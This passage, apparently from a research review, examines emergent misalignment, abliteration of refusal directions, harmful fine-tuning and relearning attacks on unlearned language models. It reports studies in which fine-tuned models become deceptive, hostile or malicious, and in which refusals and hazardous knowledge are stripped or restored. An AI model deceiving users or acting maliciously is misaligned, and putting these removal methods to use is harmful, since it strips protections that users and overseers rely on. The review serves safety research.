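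The effects of unlearning and fine-tuning are not identical, though. Qwen kept more of its refusals on bias after unlearning than after fine-tuning. Its MMLU score also stayed at about 71.5% after unlearning but fell to 65.5% after fine-tuning.

The spread also depends on which area is targeted. When the researchers targeted cybersecurity instead, Mistral's refusals on safety fell from 94% to 64% after unlearning and to 75% after fine-tuning, while its refusals on bias hardly changed. In the aligned Mistral's early activations, the safety direction overlapped with the directions for every other area, while the cybersecurity direction overlapped mainly with the one for safety. These overlaps match the spread, but with only two targeted areas, the match could be a coincidence.

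Mushtaq and colleagues call the spread emergent misalignment, but they scored only refusals and general knowledge, not whether their models gave malicious answers to open-ended, harmless questions. A model that refuses nothing might still suggest freelance work to someone who needs money, so these results give little evidence about whether the models developed a malicious character.

### Malice without lost refusals, and the reverse

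Betley and colleagues discovered the second outcome in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, but not from training on good advice about the same subjects.

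In harmful fine-tuning, the user asks for something harmful and the assistant obeys too readily. In the bad-advice data, the user asks a reasonable question and the assistant betrays them by giving an answer that could hurt them. These two kinds of example could plausibly have different effects on a model's character.

The most informative experiment used a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse. It initially scored 7% on Wang and colleagues' misalignment test, mostly because of a few narrow problems, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. It was not malicious across the test as a whole, which suggests that a lack of refusals is not enough to make a model malicious. After training on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary GPT-4o after the same training.

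A model that never learned to refuse is not quite the same as one whose refusals someone has removed. The 7% is also a reason for some caution, because the researchers think the suicide suggestions probably came from training the model to answer every query. But the experiment is good evidence that a model can lack refusals without having a malicious character.

Refusal training may still offer some protection. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for bad advice, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one. They suspect that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from answers it writes itself.

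A model can also become misaligned while refusing about as often as before. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They tested eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans, and left out test items on the subject of the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

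Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model's rate of deception rises from 0.6 to 0.8, that is half of the largest possible increase, so Δ = 0.5. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets for five of the models.

| Model | Δ, all eight behaviours | Δ, deception | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −4.1 points |
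| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +2.5 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.9 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0 points |

Gemma-3-12B became considerably more deceptive while refusing slightly more often. Twelve of the datasets had a matched control that paired the same prompts with good answers, and training on those controls caused almost no misalignment. Refusal rates could still have changed more in some areas than the average shows. Two of the eight behaviours, hallucination and sycophancy, are not malicious in any ordinary sense, and Ministral lost 6.7 points of general ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes.

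A model can therefore refuse less without behaving much more maliciously, and vice versa. In Arditi and colleagues' preliminary tests, abliterated models kept their ordinary chat personality, which fits this pattern. None of these studies tested this directly by putting the same harmless questions to abliterated, unlearned and fine-tuned copies of one model.

### A direction for misalignment

Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for the source of the malicious answers in the activations of Qwen2.5-14B. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the model gave misaligned answers to harmless questions 18.8% of the time. The researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of these misaligned answers and subtracted the average for the model's aligned answers, which gave one direction for each layer. The refusal direction comes from the same kind of subtraction, but with activations from requests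 rather than answers.

Adding this direction at a single middle layer of the ordinary chat model made up to 50% of its answers misaligned. In a model trained on the same advice using only nine small adapters, misalignment fell from 11.25% to 0% when the researchers removed each layer's own direction, and to 1% when they removed the same direction from every layer. Removing this medical model's direction also cut misalignment from 20.2% to 4.5% in a model trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports.

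A single direction can thus control emergent misalignment, much as one can control refusal, but deleting them has opposite effects. Abliteration makes a model more harmful by deleting the refusal direction, which the aligned model uses. Deleting the misalignment direction makes a fine-tuned model less harmful, so the fine-tuning must have added or strengthened that direction.

A simpler experiment complicates this account. The researchers also caused emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter. Its A is one row of numbers and its B is one column, so its output always lies along the direction B, more or less strongly depending on the input. The cosine between B and the misalignment direction at the same layer was 0.04, barely above the value of about 0.01 that two random directions in this model typically have.

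The two directions are still related. Deleting the misalignment direction from B reduced misalignment by 30%, and deleting it from the residual stream at the same layer reduced misalignment by 76%. The changes that the two directions caused in later activations were also much more alike than the directions themselves, with a cosine of up to 0.42. Different changes at one layer can evidently lead to similar activations in later layers. The weight comparisons described earlier therefore call for caution, because two nearly unrelated changes to a model can still act through the same later computation.

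### Does every bad dataset lead to the same place?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the direction is shared only among similar datasets. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice, both datasets of people asking for advice, had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from bad medical advice and insecure code averaged −0.04.

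They then tried to repair the medical model, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from it instead raised the rate to 15.28%. A direction that controls misalignment after one kind of bad training can apparently do something useful in a model that had another kind.

Li and colleagues also dispute the idea that fine-tuning switches a model to an evil character. They measured how far each test question lay from the training data in the model's activations before any bad training. The closer the question, the more evil the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only instructed to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. If bad training had given the model a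 generally evil character, distance from the training data should not have mattered so much.

But a character could also appear only in some contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversations. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate was 25% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the training data.

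A malicious character tied to coding would produce both results. It would appear rarely on everyday questions and more often on questions that resemble the training data. Li and colleagues' correlation is therefore good evidence against a uniform change of character, but weaker evidence against the persona account in general.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread of misalignment to characters in the model's pretraining data. To find them, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks each activation into a few features from a dictionary. Theirs had 2.1 million features, each with its own direction. One of the features that became more active after training on bad advice, which they call the toxic persona feature, responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations caused misaligned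 answers, and subtracting it in misaligned models suppressed such answers.

On this account, fine-tuning strengthens a character already in the model, because such a character is more likely to give the bad answers in the training data. The model then picks up the character's other habits too. Several of the other features that controlled misalignment represented sarcasm and satire, so the character is not always simply malicious.

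In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, adding one feature for a harmful "jailbreak" persona made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Most features they tried had no such effect, but random ones were far less effective at causing misalignment, which suggests that a feature's meaning matters.

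*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a later study by Soligo's group, shows that a model trained with a KL penalty can learn to give bad medical advice and change nothing else. Without the penalty, models tend to become misaligned more broadly. The study explains this with measurements: the broad solution reaches a lower loss, is more robust to small disturbances, and has more influence on a model's predictions of pretraining text. Unlike the broad solution, the narrow one presumably has to represent when to behave badly as well as the bad behaviour itself.

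*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) looked for other solutions by varying how the learning rate changed during training. It found no strong run that kept the model better aligned in general at a similar or lower training loss. This does not rule out other solutions, but it is consistent with the idea that ordinary training favours the broad one.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* by Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), models that became misaligned after training on insecure code had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before any misalignment was detectable. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 was still aligned at step 8 of 40 and then deteriorated sharply. This order seems at first to contradict the claim that the broad solution is easier, since one might expect the easier solution to appear first.

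Part of the answer may be that the internal change comes before the change in behaviour. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good ones, the toxic persona feature became more active with only 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. The timing depends on the subject. With bad medical advice, Schreiber and Goldstein's models became misaligned after only 38.6% of the task. The two findings are compatible, although nobody has followed both solutions through the same training run to check.

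### Does bad training also remove something good?

Bad-advice training appears to add something bad, and it also weakens some of the model's existing features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that many of the features whose activity fell the most in GPT-4o concern answering questions and giving advice. The feature with the largest fall is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring this feature alone brought the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned model tested, without making the answers less coherent.

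Vetter and colleagues found that the same kind of training also weakens features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity in open models. Restoring a single feature again did a lot of good:

| Model | Feature restored | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Claims about being an assistant | 22.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Warnings about safety and consent | 20.7% | 2.5% |
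| Gemma 2 9B | Polite expressions of uncertainty | 27.5% | 1.3% |

This blurs the distinction between the two routes, because training toward harm also removes something that alignment supported. But removal alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a model malicious. When OpenAI subtracted helpful features from the original GPT-4o, many of those that were best at restoring alignment had only a limited ability to cause misalignment. The misaligned persona features could both cause misalignment and restore alignment. It seems that these features actively produce bad behaviour and the helpful features restrain it.

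That conclusion assumes that good and bad character have separate directions. If both lay on one axis, weakening the good and adding the bad would be the same operation. Suppose a helpful assistant sits at −3 on an axis labelled "evil", where 0 is neutral. Deleting the "evil" axis moves the model to 0, which is three steps toward evil. Adding 3 along the axis gives the same result.

Something like this may explain a puzzling finding in *Intrinsic Guardrails* (Aneja, Mittal and colleagues, ICML 2026). When they deleted directions that separate good from bad character, including one for an "evil" persona, misalignment rose above 40%. Strengthening the directions reduced it to less than 3%. If a model normally sits on the good side of such a direction, deleting the direction removes a safeguard, and strengthening it moves the model further from evil. Li and colleagues' failed repair, in which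 deleting a misalignment direction made a model worse, could have the same cause.

How much this result blurs the distinction between undoing alignment and training toward harm depends on which model the direction was deleted from. If it was an aligned model with no further training, the deletion would have created malice by itself, which would conflict with OpenAI's result. If the model had already been fine-tuned on bad data, the deletion more likely released behaviour that was learned but partly suppressed. Aneja and colleagues used directions from an aligned model to control misalignment in fine-tuned ones, so bad training evidently leaves these directions in place.

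Even if removing good character can make a model malicious, removing refusals might not. The features that OpenAI restored concern explanation and advice, and are probably distinct from the refusal direction. Subtracting the whole alignment delta, however, removes the assistant's character along with its refusals.

### Is emergent misalignment a return to the base model?

Giordani argues in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that bad training mainly wears away alignment and lets the base model's behaviour return. He compared the base, aligned and insecure-code versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. The base and insecure-code models gave similar probabilities to the words of a harmful answer in which the assistant wishes it could kill dangerous people. The aligned model gave those words much lower probabilities.

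He also compared the three models' activations. At each layer, he took the line from the base model's average activation to the aligned model's and found each model's position along it. The insecure-code model was close to the aligned model in the early layers but moved toward the base model in the deeper ones.

A fine-tuned model can move back toward its base model along one line and still end up further from it overall. Suppose the base model is at (0, 0), the aligned model at (4, 0) and the fine-tuned model at (1, 5). Along the line between the first two, the fine-tuned model is three quarters of the way back to the base, but its distance from the base is √26, or about 5.1, compared with 4 for the aligned model. Giordani's measurement shows that the fine-tuned model lost part of what distinguished the aligned version, but not whether it also moved in another direction.

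Base models offer a better test, since they have no alignment training to lose. Schreiber and Goldstein trained two of them, from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, on secure and on insecure code. In one of two runs for each model, the version trained on insecure code was significantly more misaligned than the version trained on secure code, which erosion of alignment cannot explain. The difference was not significant in the other runs, so this evidence is only suggestive.

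In the same study, however, models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more, with a correlation of −0.60 between starting alignment and the size of the change. Schreiber and Goldstein consider this consistent with erosion, but a model that starts with a high score can also drop further. They also acknowledge that the correlation may just reflect how sensitive these models are to fine-tuning in general.

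### How often bad training makes a model malicious

Emergent misalignment is less reliable than the most striking examples suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly misaligned in both runs, and three more did so in one. Training on bad medical advice had a significant effect on all 12, but the test includes questions about harm and safety, which are close to the subject of that training.

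Across these models and GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were affected more, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size among their eight models, which had at most 70 billion parameters. The range of sizes may explain the difference, since Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation depends mostly on models with more than 200 billion parameters. The training data could also explain it, because insecure code caused no misalignment on average in Domingues and colleagues' models on the eight questions that most studies use.

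Those eight questions are a problem because Betley and colleagues chose them after seeing that they produced interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate of misalignment was 6%, compared with 20% on the original eight. A model's behaviour can also change even when its score is low. In Domingues and colleagues' models, insecure code raised discrimination (Δ = 0.18) although the standard score was zero.

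The training method affects how malicious a model becomes in ways that are hard to predict. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), training on insecure code made a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model most malicious when the adapter had rank 1. As the rank rose to 64, broad misalignment fell almost to zero. In the 14- and 7-billion-parameter versions, broad misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. A larger adapter may have enough capacity for the model to learn to write insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned, though this is only a guess.

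Superficial features of the data also have large effects. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Changing the format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average, whichever format they started from. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a difference in answer length largely explained why misaligned models seemed to recover almost immediately when trained on good examples.

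The source of the text may matter too. Vetter and colleagues collected human-written web pages, many about villains and domination, that strongly activated the misaligned features. Fine-tuning on these pages produced little coherent misalignment, even after the researchers turned them into questions and answers. After fine-tuning on new questions and answers that a language model wrote based on the same pages, up to 10.8% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned.

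## What comes back after removal

Further training can reveal whether an earlier change removed something from a model or only stopped the model from using it. Suppose someone trains a model to forget 100 unrelated dates, then retrains it on 80 of them. If it starts getting the other 20 right as well, those dates must have still been in the weights, because the model couldn't have worked them out from the 80.

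### A test for hidden knowledge

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) builds a test on this reasoning. Earlier researchers often measured how quickly a model relearned the forgotten material itself, but they had no baseline because nobody knows how many steps a model would need to learn that material for the first time.

Their definition of removal is strict. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer only if

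I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the true year had been 1949, the weights after unlearning would not have been predictably different. Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by retraining.

They split a set of independent facts into two groups, T and V, and made Llama 3 8B unlearn both. Then they retrained it on the 628 questions in T and tested it on the 157 in V. They tried three unlearning methods. One makes the forgotten text less probable while training normally on other text. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the model's activations on the forgotten topic toward a random vector. The last trains the model on wrong answers. For each method they calculated

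recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining / original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining

For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. These facts included the dates of historical events, general knowledge, and answers to questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

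The recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge came back because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70% on questions with four options, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, but guessing alone would give 25%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores leaves 36.6 of 45 points, or 81%. Most of the knowledge was still there by either measure.

Deeb and Roger also ran a necessary control. They invented names and birthdays, then took a model that had never seen any of them and trained it on the birthdays in T. Its best score on V was 31.2%, not far above chance, so learning some of the birthdays hardly helps a model guess the rest.

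When Deeb and Roger taught a model these birthdays by fine-tuning and then made it unlearn them, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods, but still high for RMU. Guessing alone gives a rate of at least 25%, so those two methods left little of the knowledge behind. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. Refusals also come mostly from training after pretraining, so they may be easier to remove completely than knowledge learned in pretraining. But the experiment tested only one set of invented facts, and the result may not apply to refusals, which are behaviours.

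Recovering a fact is strong evidence that it was hidden. Failing to recover it is weaker evidence that it is gone, because if each fact were hidden in a different place, retraining on some might not uncover the others. The test also doesn't work for a skill such as programming, which nobody can split into independent facts.

### Where unlearning stands in 2026

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for the easy recoveries. A model's activations vary much more along some directions than others. Standard unlearning mostly changes the high-variance directions, which many facts have in common, so retraining on a few facts repairs those directions for all of them. Under simplifying assumptions, the share of the change that retraining reverses along direction k is about

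1 − exp(−c·σₖ²·t)

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction, t is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. Suppose c is 0.03 and t is 100. A direction with a variance of 1 recovers 95% of the way, and one with a variance of 0.01 recovers only 3%.

Their method removes the high-variance directions from the unlearning objective, which forces training to change the remaining directions. The table gives results on Deeb and Roger's test for Llama-3.1-8B. The newer method combines this idea with two other recent techniques.

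| Questions | Original | RMU, unlearned | RMU, retrained | Newer method, unlearned | Newer method, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| Dates of events | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 25.9% | 30.9% |

The newer method also lowered scores on the general knowledge test MMLU by only about 1 point or less, compared with 8 to 20 points for RMU. So the 88% figure no longer describes the best methods, at least against this attack.

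It is less clear whether these methods erase knowledge. According to the formula, low-variance directions recover, though slowly, so a longer attack might recover more. Xiao and colleagues argue that even unlimited retraining could not reliably rebuild these directions, because the training signals along them average out across examples.

A weak attack can also make unlearning look permanent. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) tried five optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates, and three failed as attacks. One recovered nothing from any model, and another ruined every model's general performance. Attacks that used the forgotten examples recovered far more than those that used indirect substitutes.

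Harmful answers can return without any training on harmful data. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that makes a model forget everything outside a chosen field. After the model was trained further on only 400 harmless instructions, attacks on it succeeded about 40% of the time. Those instructions could hardly have taught it to give harmful answers, so the unlearning must have suppressed that ability without erasing it.

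### Telling suppression from damage

If retraining can't bring an ability back, the model may be broken. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, looked for signs of this in the activations. They made the model Yi-6B unlearn 100 batches of text, one after another, by training it to assign each batch a lower probability. Then they briefly retrained it on all the forgotten text. They measured how far the model's average activations had moved from the original's, along the two directions in which the original's activations varied most.

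| Learning rate | Accuracy on forgotten text: original, unlearned, retrained | Accuracy on other text: original, unlearned, retrained | Shift in activations: unlearned, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 78.9%, 16.8%, 80.8% | 65.5%, 14.4%, 65.2% | 9.6, 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 78.9%, 9.1%, 80.0% | 65.5%, 6.2%, 65.0% | 11.5, 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 78.9%, 0.1%, 2.1% | 65.5%, 0.0%, 1.8% | 133.2, 104.6 |

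Accuracy collapsed in all three models after unlearning, but their activations already differed before any retraining. Activations in the model that never recovered had shifted more than ten times as much as in the other two. Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight, showed a similar pattern.

The recovery on forgotten text is weak evidence by itself, since the models were retrained on that text and could have learned it again. But the second model's accuracy also rose from 6.2% to 65.0% on the other text, which was not in the retraining data. A brief round of training on different text could not have taught the model that much, so most of its abilities must have survived the apparent collapse. Xu and colleagues explain that small weight changes near a model's output can wreck its predictions while leaving its earlier layers largely intact.

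They also looked for a method that permanently removes the targeted material without other damage. The closest one updates only selected weights. It cut Yi-6B's accuracy on the forgotten text from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated text raised this only to 31.5%. But accuracy on other text also fell by 14 points. The retraining was mild, too. In their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forgotten text had been enough to restore performance.

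Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, examined the same problem across 12 unlearning methods. For each weight θᵢ they calculated

Fᵢ = average of (∂L/∂θᵢ)²

where L is the model's loss on a passage of text. This is a form of Fisher information. They measured how much it changed on hazardous text, on harmless text from the same fields, and on general text. Then they gave 11 of the unlearned models, all versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a fixed amount of retraining.

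| Change caused by unlearning | Models | Accuracy regained on hazardous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 3 | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Large on hazardous text, small on general text | 5 | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Large on general text too | 3 | 0.0 to 1.2 points |

Two of these groups regained almost nothing. In three models, unlearning had barely done anything, so there was nothing to regain. In another three, it had damaged the models so much that they predicted ordinary text very badly, with perplexity at least 100 times higher than before. Someone who looked only at resistance to retraining might have ranked these broken models as the most successful.

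Across the 11 models, those that changed more on hazardous text also tended to show a larger recovery (rank correlation 0.65). So a change concentrated on hazardous text does not mean the knowledge is gone. I would not read much more into the correlation, because some of it probably reflects the difference between methods that worked and methods that did nothing.

The same doubt applies to Kabir and Tiganj's failure to repair refusals in their fine-tuned models.

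### How harmless text brings knowledge back

*BLUR* (2025) found that harmless text revives forgotten knowledge more effectively when it is closer to the forgotten topic. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, dispute this because the earlier study used sets of text of different sizes, so some models received more training than others. When they equalised the number of training steps and took each model's best score, most of the advantage disappeared. When the forgotten topic was Harry Potter, even meaningless Latin filler text worked about as well as text about the books.

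They suspected that the form of the sentences mattered more than their topic. To test this, they took a Llama-2 model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and made it forget ten of them. They then retrained it on one of two sets. The first contained other facts about the forgotten authors, such as their birthplaces. The second asked for the full names of different authors, in the same wording as the questions about the forgotten names.

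Training on the second set restored the forgotten names much more effectively, although the set contained none of them. After 50 steps of one unlearning method, training on the first set restored nothing, while training on the second restored names within a few updates.

The names come back because the answers all began with nearly the same phrase, "The full name of the author", and unlearning lowered the probability of this phrase more than that of the names. Suppose the model originally gave the phrase a probability of 0.9, and the right name a probability of 0.9 once it had written the phrase, so the full answer had a probability of 0.81. If unlearning cuts the phrase to 0.001 and the name to 0.5, the full answer's probability drops to 0.0005 and the name seems to be gone. If retraining on other authors' names then restores the phrase to 0.9, the full answer's probability rises to 0.45,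 even with the name still at 0.5.

When the researchers paraphrased the questions in many ways before unlearning, the model had to suppress the names themselves. After 50 steps of this, the names no longer came back.

Refusal training may have the same weakness, since it mostly changes the first tokens of an answer. Training on harmless instruction data, in which every answer starts by helping, could restore the original openings, much as the names of other authors restored the phrase. Yoon and colleagues also found that models trained to refuse questions about the forgotten facts recovered those facts far more easily than models that had gone through unlearning.

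### Models that never learned the material

A proper control for these tests is a model that was never trained on the material. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove documents related to hazardous biology. The stricter filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents, and the filtered models were about as good as the unfiltered ones at everything else.

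The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using 305 million tokens of scientific text over about 10,000 steps. The models remained resistant throughout. Attackers had defeated earlier defences added after pretraining in at most several hundred steps.

Circuit breaking, one of the other defences, trains a model to scramble its activations when it reads hazardous text. When O'Brien and colleagues trained a circuit-broken model on harmless Wikipedia articles, its knowledge of hazardous biology quickly came back. Training the filtered models on the same articles did not change their scores, so the difference must come from what was already in the models' weights.

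*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compared how much training on the target material each kind of model needs to catch up with an ordinary one. A model that had unlearned the material with RMU caught up within 50 steps (13 million tokens), while a model trained on strictly filtered data needed 350 steps (92 million tokens).

The gap between unlearning and filtering depends a good deal on the filter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that, for models of 1.8 billion parameters, filtering out whole documents increased the training needed to only 1.5 times what RMU required, while removing individual tokens increased it to 13 times. A document-level filter probably misses stray passages in documents that are mostly about something else, so those models may still have learned some of the material. The gap also grew with model size.

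Slow relearning doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge, however. *DETER* (2026) filtered the pretraining data and also suppressed learning about the target subject during pretraining. The resulting models needed more than twice as much fine-tuning to learn the subject as models with filtering alone. Suppression can evidently make a model slower to learn a subject than one that was never taught it, so relearning time partly measures how hard the model is to train.

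### Refusals that return after abliteration

Recovery can also make a model safer. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) abliterated five aligned models and then fine-tuned them on OpenOrca, a large collection of ordinary instructions. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model refused.

| Model | Aligned | Abliterated | Abliterated, then fine-tuned |
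|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97 | 8 | 63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 1 | 51 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 | 4 | 45 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 12 | 86 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 |

The obvious explanation is that fine-tuning put the deleted direction back. To check, the researchers measured how strongly each edited matrix W could write along the refusal direction r:

ρ = (‖rᵀW_fine-tuned‖ − ‖rᵀW_abliterated‖) / (‖rᵀW_aligned‖ − ‖rᵀW_abliterated‖)

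If a matrix's strength along r was 10 before abliteration, 0 afterwards and 0.1 after fine-tuning, then ρ is 0.01. The measured average was 0.010 and the highest value was 0.019, even though the models had regained most of their refusals on average. Fine-tuning changed the weights along r more than along random directions, but the pattern of these changes was almost unrelated to the one that abliteration had deleted.

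Refusals in the fine-tuning data are a simpler explanation for this recovery than elasticity, the proposed pull back toward pretrained behaviour. Elasticity doesn't explain it well, because refusals come mainly from alignment training. Glass and colleagues estimate that about 0.1% of the OpenOrca examples were refusals, which they deliberately kept. The same fine-tuning raised refusals in the ordinary aligned SOLAR from 60 to 79, so the examples could evidently teach a model to refuse more.

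After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the five models still refused only 7% of harmful requests on average, even though the reward favoured safe answers. That training included no example refusals, and a model that almost never refuses produces few for the reward to reinforce. But the two kinds of training also used different data and settings, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

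Glass and colleagues did not identify how the models regained their refusals. The models may have stored refusal redundantly. Suppose a model has two routes from its harm signal to a refusal, with strengths a and b, and refuses when (a + b)x is greater than 1, where x is the strength of the harm signal. In the aligned model, a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, so it refuses a request with x = 1. Abliteration sets a to 0, which lowers (a + b)x to 0.5, and the model no longer refuses the request. If fine-tuning then raises b to 1.2, the model refuses again even though a is still 0.

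Alternatively, b may have been 0 in the aligned model, and fine-tuning created the route. Under either explanation, refusals would return without the edit being reversed, but the amount of training needed would differ. If a weak second route already existed, an abliterated model should need fewer example refusals than a base model that had never learned to refuse. Glass and colleagues did not include such a base model, which would serve as the same kind of comparison as the never-taught birthdays in Deeb and Roger's study.

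Abliterated models usually still recognise harm, so training that builds a new route to refusal might only need to reconnect that recognition to a refusal. The retrained model could then refuse about as often as it originally did, but by a different mechanism. In that case, deleting the old refusal direction again should have little effect, though the researchers did not test this.

### Ability and willingness

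A model gives a useful harmful answer only if it has the relevant ability and doesn't refuse. Relearning restores ability, while abliteration removes the tendency to refuse without teaching the model anything. Harmful fine-tuning could do either or both, depending on the model and the examples.

In an ordinary aligned model, a small amount of harmful fine-tuning must mostly change the model's willingness to comply. Qi, Zeng and colleagues needed only five weight updates to undo many of Llama-2's refusals, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still lacked the removed knowledge after about 10,000. The models and tests were different, but a gap this large is hard to explain if both kinds of training changed the models in the same way.

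Filtering seems to work much less well against a model's willingness to do harm than against harmful knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from another group, which had filtered toxic and harmful text out of the pretraining data. These models were not consistently harder to fine-tune toward harm than unfiltered ones. The researchers suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be toxic or comply with a request. If so, filtering can remove that knowledge, but almost any fluent model can still learn to comply.

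In another of their experiments, the prompt included a passage containing the answer to a question about hazardous biology. The filtered models did well, since they could still read and reason about facts they had not learned. Circuit-broken models often failed even with the passage. None of the defences, alone or combined, held up when a model was both fine-tuned and given a passage.

Filtered models could also show what harmful fine-tuning changes. Researchers could align a filtered and an unfiltered model in the same way, then abliterate one copy of each and fine-tune another on a few harmful examples. Both abliterated copies should comply with harmful requests, but only the unfiltered one should get the facts right. If the fine-tuned copies followed the same pattern, the examples would have changed only the models' willingness to comply.

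A model that has undergone unlearning would be a more complicated case, because the same few examples could remove its refusals and also revive knowledge that unlearning had hidden. Willingness to give harmful answers can return without the full ability to give them, as happened when Orgad and colleagues' edited models were retrained.
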